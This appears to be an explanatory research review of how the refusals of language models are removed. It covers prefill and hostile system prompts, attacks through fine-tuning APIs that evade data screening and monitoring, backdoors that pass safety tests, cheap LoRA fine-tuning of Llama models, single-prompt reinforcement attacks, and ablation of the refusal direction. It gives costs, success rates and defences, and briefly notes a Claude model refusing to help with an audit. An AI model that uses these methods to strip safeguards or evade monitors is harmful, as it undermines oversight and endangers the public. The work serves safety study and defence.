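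The jailbreak tax depends on whether the model still reasons before answering. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of competition-style maths problems. When the prefill skipped the reasoning, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost all of the general strategies. The prefill written specifically for GPT-OSS kept the reasoning and lowered the score by only 4.8 points. Qwen3-Next lost little or nothing under most strategies. Struppek and colleagues point out that someone who wants facts may not care much about lost reasoning ability. It would matter more for a long technical project.

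They also used GPT-5.2 to compare the harmful answers from prefilled and abliterated models for clarity, completeness and depth. It rated the prefilled answers higher in 86.9% of comparisons for GPT-OSS, but the abliterated ones higher in 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and the requests were mostly general questions that needed little reasoning, so the results don't show that prefilling would help with a difficult step in making a weapon.

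### When safeguards only expect fine-tuning

Some developers have tried to build open-weight models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* examines whether these safeguards also withstand cheaper attacks that involve no training. It covers three models:

- Qwen3.5-9B, with about 9 billion weights
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into the initial training
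- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, a kind meant to make the model useless if someone fine-tunes it for harm

One set of attacks combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other suppressed refusal inside the model's activations. Harmful answers rose substantially on standard safety tests, and the study concludes that safeguards against harmful fine-tuning remain brittle under these attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about other hardened models.

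This is expected, because a self-destructive safeguard does its damage in response to further training, and an attacker who changes only the input never triggers it. The study argues that developers should test prompts, internal representations and weights before releasing a model, which seems right, since an attacker will try the easiest of the three first. The combined attack is weaker evidence about system prompts on their own, because prefilling is so effective that it could account for much of the increase. All three models are also small, though Struppek and colleagues' results suggest that greater size alone wouldn't have protected them.

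### Which APIs still accept a prefilled reply

Software developers first used prefilling to make a model answer in a fixed format or skip an introduction. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an earlier guide for customers, called it a "powerful technique" and recommended it for keeping Claude in character during role-play.

Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from its newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models, and Claude Mythos Preview, reject any request that ends with a partly written reply. The company suggests using system prompt instructions or a separate tool for fixed formats instead. The page gives no reason for the change, so it may not have been a safety measure, but it still closes this route on those models.

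Older models still accept prefilling until Anthropic retires them. Anthropic has set retirement dates of 30 November 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22 January 2027 for Claude Opus 4.5, but lists none for the small Haiku 4.5. Newer models allow it only when a model refuses partway through an answer. The customer can then ask another model to continue from the text already written, but can't change that text, so this is of little use for a prefill attack.

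Anthropic's decision applies only to its own models. Struppek and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that several providers' APIs supported prefilling. Whether an attacker can use prefilling depends on the model as well as the provider, and this can change when the provider updates its service.

### What still works when the system prompt is hostile

A hostile system prompt can weaken a model's own refusals, but it doesn't switch off separate safeguards on the provider's computers. Claude Fable 5, for example, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners with some of the safeguards lifted. Fable 5 adds classifiers that look for certain uses in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. When the cybersecurity classifiers detect such a use, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. An operator whose system prompt stopped Fable 5 from refusing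 would still have to get past the classifiers.

Anthropic concludes from its own and outside testing that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That conclusion covers attacks in general. It would be useful to know how the classifiers perform when the system prompt is malicious, for instance when an operator instructs the model to disguise its answers.

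The classifiers also protect only against the subjects they cover, and neither of Grok's outbursts involved weapons or hacking. To stop a business customer from producing material like those outbursts, a provider would need a different filter, a model that refuses to write it regardless of the system prompt, or staff who notice what the customer is doing.

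## Fine-tuning through a company's own service: OpenAI, 2023 to 2027

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects last, whereas a system prompt has to be sent with every request. In August 2023 OpenAI began letting ordinary API customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models this way. Presumably very few of those customers were attackers, but the service let anyone with a paid account alter a closed model's weights.

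### What the customer can and can't change

OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, recommends fine-tuning to make a model answer in a consistent format or to get a small, cheap model to do one task well. The customer uploads a file of example conversations and gets back the name of a new model to send requests to.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write out what this training does. Each example *i* contains a system prompt *s*ᵢ, a user's message *u*ᵢ and the answer *a*ᵢ that the customer wants. If θ stands for the original weights, training looks for the change Δθ that minimises

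Σᵢ −log *P*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ)

which means making the wanted answers as probable as possible. The customer supplies the examples, while the provider calculates Δθ and keeps it. In 2023 the only training setting that OpenAI let customers choose was the number of passes through the data.

The fine-tuning loss is summed over only the customer's examples. It doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse what it refused before, so the model can come to refuse less often even when nobody is trying to remove its refusals.

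### Three places to check

A company that runs a fine-tuning service can check the training data, the finished model and every later request. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, checks the first two automatically. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a scan of the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the scan finds anything too severe, the job fails before training starts. After training, a second system holds simulated conversations with the tuned model, and Microsoft won't deploy the model if it gives too many harmful answers. None of the four categories is specifically about weapons or hacking, though violence presumably covers some weapons content.

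OpenAI tests the finished model against a longer list of categories, which includes advice on committing illegal acts. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, each category has its own pass threshold, and failing any of them blocks deployment. Both companies tell the customer which categories failed. An honest customer needs that information to fix a dataset, but it also gives an attacker some idea of what to change.

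The provider can also monitor a tuned model once it is in use. In their announcement of GPT-4o fine-tuning on OpenAI's website, Peng, Allard and Heidel wrote that the company continuously ran automated safety tests on tuned models and monitored how customers used them. In principle, a provider can also apply the same output classifiers to a tuned model as to its main product, since both run on the same computers.

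### Ten examples, twenty cents

Qi and colleagues tested the service within weeks of its launch. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which cost less than $0.20. They then tested the model on 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, the share of answers with the highest score, rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after.

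None of the test requests appeared in the training examples. Ten examples can't teach a model much about malware or fraud, so the attack must have released knowledge the model already had. Using 100 examples made little difference, producing a rate of 91.8%. The tuned models kept their general abilities and did slightly better on some tasks, so this attack had little or no jailbreak tax.

The twenty cents covered only the training job. The researchers spent little on data because they took their examples from an existing research collection. OpenAI's service did all the technical work of training, so someone with no knowledge of machine learning could have carried out the attack.

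| Training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| 10 examples with nothing openly harmful in them | 0% | 87.3% |
| Alpaca, a harmless public dataset | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Dolly, a harmless public dataset | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The starting rates differ because each test used its own system prompt. For the second row, the researchers designed the examples to weaken refusals without containing forbidden material. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers, which the researchers used with no hostile aim.

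Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why fine-tuning on harmless data erodes a model's safety. The model may forget some of its safety training as its weights change, or being helpful may conflict with avoiding harm, so that training on the first weakens the second. Refusals of malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened the most. This is a hazard for honest customers, because a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for schoolchildren might assume that it still refuses everything the original refused, and never test it.

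OpenAI was already screening training data, but all of these datasets passed. Better screening was possible for the openly harmful examples. In a set of 100 of them, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, while GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged every example. Neither caught the ten examples in the second row. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing and discussed improvements. They said these discussions might lead to safeguards that weren't in place during their tests.

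GPT-4 had the same weakness. In December 2023, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues reported in *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* that fine-tuning on 15 harmful examples or 100 harmless ones could remove its core safeguards.

### Fifty dollars against stricter screening

By 2025 the simplest of these attacks no longer worked well against the major services. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a study led by FAR.AI, reports that some earlier attacks fail against newer moderation systems, while others remove only part of the safeguards or degrade the model's answers. The study tested whether a better attack could still succeed on the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku (through Amazon's Bedrock service).

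Jailbreak-tuning fine-tunes a model to be especially susceptible to one jailbreak prompt, which the attacker then uses in later requests. OpenAI and Bedrock screened the training data, but researchers got past both screens. Google's Vertex AI didn't screen it.

The measure was StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the target complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The most effective form of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more on nearly every model. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples alone scored about 0.35. Several strong jailbreak prompts without fine-tuning scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. In several cases, newer models were more vulnerable than older ones.

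Fine-tuning jobs on the closed models cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. That is at least 250 times the price of the 2023 attack, but most people who wanted to run one could still afford it. Preparing a job also became quick once the method existed. Removing the refusals from GPT-4.1 took the team ten minutes of engineering and less than an hour in total, excluding the months FAR.AI spent developing the method on earlier models.

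High scores don't prove that the answers were useful, because StrongREJECT doesn't check whether they are correct. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an earlier progress report, describes a tuned version of an open DeepSeek model that scored above 93%. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality of its answers had dropped considerably. The closed models seem to have fared better. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, three of the four OpenAI models tested did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, and only GPT-4.1 mini got worse. This is some evidence about general ability, but nobody tested whether the models could help with a real crime.

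Murphy, Bowen and their co-authors conclude that releasing any fine-tunable model amounts to releasing its "evil twin", an equally capable model that will help with anything. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the ten-example study, argues more moderately that a fine-tuning service brings the risk of a closed model closer to that of an open one, so policymakers should pay less attention to the distinction.

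The comparison with an evil twin goes too far for closed models. According to the progress report itself, a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks it describes, and the companies barely seemed to be trying. The attacks therefore defeated the models' refusals and the screening of training data, but they were never tested against a serious output filter, which a provider can add at any time.

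The tuned models also weren't these companies' best. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in a family that Anthropic released in 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI's guide listed GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini as the families open to fine-tuning, though OpenAI was already recommending GPT-5.6 for new work. An attacker who used the service therefore got a compliant model that was a generation or more behind in capability.

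### Why screening examples one by one isn't enough

The usual screen is a classifier that reads each training example separately. As *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the practice, a provider rejects a dataset that contains too much flagged content. If *C*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) is 1 when the classifier flags example *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the simplest version of the rule is to reject the dataset when

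Σᵢ *C*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) > τ

for some threshold τ. If every example really is harmless on its own, even a perfect classifier gives a sum of zero, and lowering the threshold doesn't help. The harm lies in what the examples do together, which this rule never looks at.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that the same problem affects the monitoring of later requests. They built attacks in which each training example and each exchange with the fine-tuned model was innocuous when read alone. These attacks got answers to harmful multiple-choice questions through OpenAI's service, and evaded an improved monitoring system the researchers had designed, which caught other fine-tuning attacks.

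Their argument applies to any defence that judges items separately, but the demonstration only involves picking answers from a list. Each answer conveys far less than a page of instructions, so an attacker would need many such exchanges to learn anything substantial. Screening is also still worthwhile against less careful attackers, who would need to spend only twenty cents without it.

Later in the process, the provider can also mix its own refusal examples into every customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate after training fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With the harmless Alpaca data, adding refusal examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to about 20%.

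The provider can also test the finished model, as OpenAI and Microsoft do. But these tests can miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a request contains a signal known to the attacker. In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, a model with a backdoor had a harmfulness rate of 63.3% when the signal was present but 4.2% on the ordinary test, so it would probably have passed a standard safety test.

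### Auditing a tuned model before anyone uses it

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, try to solve both problems by having an AI agent investigate fine-tuning jobs. The agent can read the training data, have other models summarise all of it, question the original and tuned models side by side, and write code. It can also run a standard set of harmful requests and adapt them to whatever attack it suspects from the data. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider chooses the score at which to block a model.

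The test set contained eight attacks from earlier research, all of which had passed the existing checks on OpenAI's service, and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. The agent audited each attack and each harmless job 20 times with each set of tools. Because the provider can catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms, the researchers reported detection rates at several false-alarm rates.

| What the auditor could do | Caught with no false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
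|---|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run the standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data, question the models and adapt the harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Use all the tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data was the most useful single tool, because the auditor learned from it what to ask the model. Questioning the model without seeing the data first was nearly useless, since many of the attacks stay hidden unless the auditor knows how to trigger them.

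The 56.2% detection rate is encouraging for attacks that had evaded everything else, but it rests on a small sample. Five harmless jobs were audited 20 times each, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits. If no false alarms are allowed, detection with all the tools falls to 6.2%, while the smaller set of tools in the row above still catches 45.3%. A provider would want to know how the auditor does on thousands of real customers' jobs before relying on it.

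Some of the false alarms may also have been partly right. The 2023 study found that harmless data can weaken refusals, and the auditor sometimes noticed real damage in a model whose owner meant no harm. Even with better detection, providers would still need a policy on whether to block such models.

False alarms matter because attackers are rare. If one fine-tuning job in a thousand is malicious, an auditor that detects 56% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 56 of the 100 malicious jobs among 100,000 and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones. A large company could have people review that many cases, but automatic bans would mostly affect innocent customers.

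An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of being detected, at least one of three would go undetected 82% of the time. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, and a provider that closes accounts after the first detection would make each new attempt harder.

Egler and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to work with some of the material.

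### OpenAI closes the service

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it notified customers that the service would close in stages, and its page of retired products lists them. An earlier version of that page, *Deprecations*, gives the October date for the oldest tuned models.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never used fine-tuning can no longer start |
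| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can start a new job |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with all tuned versions of them |

Fine-tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the base model they came from. A model trained on the final day of fine-tuning will normally run for eight days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

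OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because customers need it less. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email telling developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". A year earlier, OpenAI had been recommending fine-tuning to large companies. A customer who posted part of the email on OpenAI's forum, under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the company wanted to save money.

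None of these reasons concerns safety, and there is no good evidence that safety played a part, but the closure still removes the attack. Since May, an outsider has needed access to an existing customer's account to train a new model, and since July that customer must also have been using a tuned model recently. After 6 January, even an account like that won't allow training a new model on OpenAI's own service.

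### Where customers can still fine-tune a closed model

OpenAI's models may remain available for fine-tuning elsewhere. In February 2026, Microsoft announced on its company blog that existing Microsoft Foundry customers could keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for longer (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Microsoft runs its own copies of the models and sets its own timetable, so OpenAI's dates don't automatically apply there.

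When OpenAI announced that it would close its service, business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Sawers reported in May 2026. How much an attacker could gain from these services depends on which models they offer and what checks the provider runs. In the 2025 tests, the only Claude model available was the small Claude 3 Haiku, and Vertex AI was the only service that didn't screen training data. If Google hasn't changed that, the least protected of the three services has outlasted OpenAI's.

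## Fine-tuning downloaded weights: the Llama models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it much as OpenAI's customers did, but on their own machine, where no company checks the training examples or the answers. Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, has the best record of what this costs because researchers removed refusals from successive generations and reported what they spent.

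### Llama 2 in 2023: under $200

Meta worked hard to make Llama 2-Chat refuse unsafe requests. Its paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes three stages of safety training. Meta first trained the model on examples of safe answers, then rewarded answers that a separate model rated as safe. Finally, it added a safety reminder to prompts, collected the model's answers, and trained the model to give the same answers without the reminder. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first stage alone involved more than 350 people.

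Gade and colleagues then undid this training in the version with 13 billion weights, using less than $200 of rented computing. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, the model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 2%. Given three tries, the altered model answered every request. Gade and colleagues estimate that the computing for the model's initial training cost about $553,000, at least 2,700 times as much as removing the refusals.

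The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, was the most capable open-weight model available when Meta released it. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed its refusals with one graphics processor and again spent less than $200, which this time included generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the altered one refused 5. A person read all the altered model's answers to check for refusals the automatic count had missed. General ability didn't suffer, as the score on the MMLU knowledge test went from 62% to 63%.

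A simple jailbreak prompt was less reliable than fine-tuning. With the prompt, the original Llama 2 models still refused between 35% and 55% of the AdvBench requests.

The work needed some skill, but according to *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, a post announcing the result, one engineer did most of it. The post also mentions an easier route, which was to download a chatbot that hobbyists had already made from the base version of Llama 2. Meta had published this version, which had no refusal training, and the hobbyists fine-tuned it on examples without any refusals. Gade and colleagues tested a popular chatbot of this kind, which refused 13% of the AdvBench requests and gave less helpful answers than their own model.

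### Low-rank adaptation

Both teams worked with very little hardware, and for the 70B model the main reason was low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA. A language model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves each grid *W* as it is and adds a correction, so that an input *x* produces

*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

where *B* is a tall, thin matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. Their product has the same dimensions as *W*, but training has to find far fewer numbers. If *W* is 8,000 by 8,000, it contains 64 million weights. If *B* is 8,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 8,000, they contain 128,000 between them, which is 500 times fewer. The number 8 is the rank in this example. It limits how many independent ways the correction can change the result, and a low rank is enough when the change in behaviour is simple.

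LoRA also saves memory. The original weights stay fixed, so they can be stored less precisely, in fewer bytes, during training. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion weights takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory. For a model with 70 billion weights, LoRA needs about 70 to 80 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which fits on one large processor, and can need as little as 35 gigabytes at half a byte per weight.

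The training produces a file called an adapter, which contains *A* and *B* for each grid. Lermen and colleagues compare it to a plugin because anyone who has the original model can add it. For Llama 3, the adapter is under 100 megabytes, while the 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. One person can therefore do the fine-tuning and share only the adapter.

Training fewer parameters with LoRA doesn't reduce the damage to safety. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) examined LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, and found that versions trained with LoRA gave more harmful answers than versions fully fine-tuned on the same data. The study suggests that LoRA learns more from small datasets, including from the few harmful examples in this one. After the researchers removed those examples and retrained the models, the two methods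 gave similar results.

### Llama 3 in 2024: under $2.50

Removing refusals became much cheaper with Llama 3. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, removed them from the 8B version in 5 minutes and from the 70B version in 45 minutes. The same could be done to the 8B version in half an hour on a free cloud service.

| Model | Year | Cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 2023 | Under $200 | Computing |
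| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 2023 | Under $200 | Computing and generating the training examples |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | Under $0.50 | Computing (5 minutes) |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | Under $2.50 | Computing (45 minutes) |

The cost of fine-tuning the 70B models fell by less than the 80-fold difference between the $200 and $2.50 limits. The $2.50 leaves out a cost that the $200 included, because Volkov reused thousands of training examples from the two earlier projects. Much of the rest of the saving came from better software. One improvement in how the processor schedules its work, developed for fine-tuning in general, made training eight times faster.

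Volkov also describes a longer fall in processor time, from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The models compared are roughly equal in ability but differ in size. The first figure is an estimate for a model with 65 billion weights and the last is for one with 8 billion, so a good part of the fall comes from developers fitting the same ability into a smaller model.

The altered models answered most harmful requests. On questions about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the share that the 70B model answered rose from 7% to 96%, and on cybercrime it rose from 39% to 100%. For the 8B model, the share rose from 4% to 96% on weapons and drugs and from 18% to 87% on cybercrime. Volkov warns that these figures count attempts to answer, and that a model producing gibberish could also score well.

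Fine-tuning reduced the models' capabilities somewhat, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. General knowledge scores barely changed, but scores on a short version of a grade-school maths test fell from 76% to 68% for the 8B model and from 92% to 87% for the 70B model.

Volkov expected the cost to fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025. For models of this size, that would make almost no difference to who can carry out the attack, because hardly anyone who could do it for 25 cents would be put off by $2.50. Someone still has to collect examples and know how to train a model, but others may already have done that work. A good altered version of Llama 3 70B appeared online within 20 days of the model's release.

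### Why so little training is enough

Removing refusals only releases knowledge the model already has, so it doesn't help with requests for text the model hasn't memorised. When a request was for copyrighted text, Volkov counted a success only if the model reproduced the text correctly. Fine-tuning barely changed the 70B model's score on this test, which went from 33% to 32%.

A model's willingness to comply spreads easily from one subject to another. Lermen and colleagues included no copyright requests in their training examples, yet judging from their figures, the altered model refused only about 12 of 103 such requests. It had evidently learned to comply in general. This is much simpler to learn than the answers to hundreds of separate questions, so a small change to the weights can be enough.

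Fine-tuning on even a few safe answers can also weaken a model's refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 51 harmful examples, and the share of dangerous biology requests it answered rose from 0% to 73%. They then started again from the original model and used 50 examples with only safe answers, some of them refusals, and the share rose to 74%. Each run updated the weights fewer than ten times. It's hard to see how 50 safe answers could teach a model to help with biological weapons, so the training must have weakened something that was holding the answers back. An earlier section described the same effect in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, though there the harmless data weakened refusals much less than the harmful data did.

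### One training prompt

The amount of data needed has since fallen to a single training prompt with no example answer. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, used one fairly mild request for misinformation to weaken the refusals of 15 open models. The models came from six families and had between 7 and 20 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B was among them.

Ordinary fine-tuning needs an answer for the model to imitate. In this method, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Companies use the same kind of training to make models safer, but here compliant answers score higher. The attack needs only one prompt, but generating and scoring many answers takes computing power. The researchers also adjusted the settings for each family of models, which takes some skill.

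The effect can be large. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from answering 13% of requests on Sorry-Bench to answering 93%, though some of the test's 44 categories are as mild as legal or medical advice. On StrongREJECT, which also scores the quality of answers, the model rose from 0% to 46%. Its maths score rose slightly, from 79% to 82%, but its score for following detailed instructions fell from 69% to 59%.

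Russinovich and colleagues compared methods across all 15 models by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of general ability that the model kept. The single prompt scored 79% on this measure, only two points less than a full set of training prompts, which scored 81%. Published abliterated versions of the same models averaged 69%.

The training seems to change how the model rates harm as well as how it words its replies. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9. The average rating fell from 8.0 before the attack to 6.0 after it, and 93 of the requests got a lower rating. The model may have come to treat harmful requests as less harmful, but its stated ratings are only indirect evidence of what drives its refusals.

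An experiment on image generators supports the idea that the attack releases existing abilities. Russinovich and colleagues trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion on sexual prompts, and the rate of harmful images in response to such prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%. Violent and disturbing images increased less, and less consistently. The researchers suggest that removing a language model's refusals is enough to make it answer harmful requests, because it already learned about every subject in its initial training. An image generator may never have learned to draw some kinds of harmful content, so the attack may not make it produce that content.

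In its announcement, Microsoft (2026) says that safety training still reduces harmful output in many real products. It advises companies that adapt models to their own needs to test safety again after any fine-tuning. Retesting would catch accidental damage, but it would not stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

### The safety gap from 1 billion to 405 billion weights

Dombrowski and colleagues, of FAR.AI, use their estimate of dangerous capability, the knowledge score times the share of dangerous requests answered, to measure what removing the safeguards adds. They call the increase the safety gap. With *A* for the knowledge score and *C* for the share answered,

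safety gap = (*A* × *C*) after removal − (*A* × *C*) before removal

The table gives their results for biology after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples, with the gap calculated from their published figures.

| Llama model | Knowledge score, as released | Requests answered before | Requests answered after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
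| 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |

The gap roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but it dips at 70B because that model already answered 18% of the dangerous requests as released, which left less for the attack to add. A small gap can therefore mean either that the safeguards were weak or that the model is harmless. The capability after removal is a better guide to the danger, and it rises with each increase in model size, from 0.33 for the 1B model to 0.68 for the 405B one.

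A little under half of that rise comes from the larger models answering a higher share of requests after the same kind of fine-tuning (80% compared with 58%), rather than from greater knowledge. However, the measure overstates the capability of small models, because guesses make up more of their knowledge score. After correcting for guesses, the largest model's capability is about 2.6 times that of the smallest, instead of about twice.

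Attackers gained more from larger models, which also had a smaller jailbreak tax, meaning they lost less quality. The largest model's rating on harmless trivia questions fell from 97% to 92%, while the 1B model's fell from 80% to 58%.

A second family, Qwen 2.5, showed the same overall pattern, except in its smallest model. That model answered 74% of the dangerous biology requests as released, but only 51% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. It had so few refusals to remove that the training seems mostly to have made it worse. Fine-tuning the model with 72 billion weights raised the share from 21% to 92%.

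Two families aren't enough to establish a general law, but the study shows a problem with testing only the released version. The released 1B and 405B models answered 2% and 3% of the dangerous requests, so a developer who never tried removing the refusals would judge them about equally safe.

### Running the largest models

The 405B model was also harder to attack because FAR.AI's toolkit couldn't fine-tune a model that large on the team's eight high-end processors. The researchers had to write separate code that stored the weights more compactly. Today's largest open models are several times bigger.

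Removing their refusals still seems cheap. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that Yong and colleagues did it for about $500 in April 2026 on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The altered model apparently kept nearly all its abilities. *Automated draft from LLL*, a newsletter written by software, says the work took about ten hours and reduced refusals from 100% to 5%. Both accounts are second-hand, so the exact numbers may be wrong. If they are right, the attack cost at least 200 times as much as on Llama 3 70B, for a model about 14 times the size, but an individual could still afford it.

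Some newer models need much more memory to run. Moonshot AI's documentation for one of them, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights stored at four bits each. They occupy about 1,400 gigabytes, 40 times as much as Llama 2 70B at the same precision. Holding the weights alone would take at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, which greatly reduces the computation but not the memory needed by much, because the next token may need different weights.

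At the $1.50 per processor-hour that Gade and colleagues assumed in 2023, 18 processors would cost $27 an hour, or about $650 a day. At that rate, running one of the largest models for a single day could cost more than the attack. Rental prices have changed since then, but removing the refusals is still a one-off expense, while every user has to run the model or find someone who will.

A private individual can avoid buying the hardware. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, notes that a cloud company can run an open-weight model for its customers. This spreads the cost over many users, but it also means a company could again screen the traffic or close an account. An attacker who wants no oversight has to rent bare machines or find a host that ignores misuse.

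Sometimes an attacker has little to remove. TechInformed reports that when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. For such requests, the cost of using the model may be the only barrier.

The hardware needed to attack a model of a given ability also decreases over time. Volkov compares the first Llama (65 billion weights), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Microsoft's Phi-3 (3.8 billion), which all score around 68% on MMLU. Phi-3 needs about a seventeenth of the memory that the first Llama does. If that trend continues, a model as capable as those that need a rack of processors today will eventually run on a single processor, and its refusals will be no harder to remove.

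## Steering activations and editing weights to suppress refusal

Fine-tuning can remove refusals even if the attacker doesn't know how the model produces them. An attacker can also find the part of the model's computation that leads to a refusal and suppress it directly, without any training. This became practical in 2024, when *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues) showed that refusal in many open chat models depends largely on one direction in their activations.

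### The refusal direction

As a model processes a text, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, and each layer adds a positive or negative amount to each number. Just as two numbers can give a position on a map, this list can give a position in a space with several thousand dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space.

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and averaged the activations for each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives an arrow that points from the harmless instructions towards the harmful ones:

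*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

Let *r̂* be the same arrow shortened to length one. For any activation *x*, the product *r̂* · *x* says how far *x* extends in that direction. Subtracting this part leaves

*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

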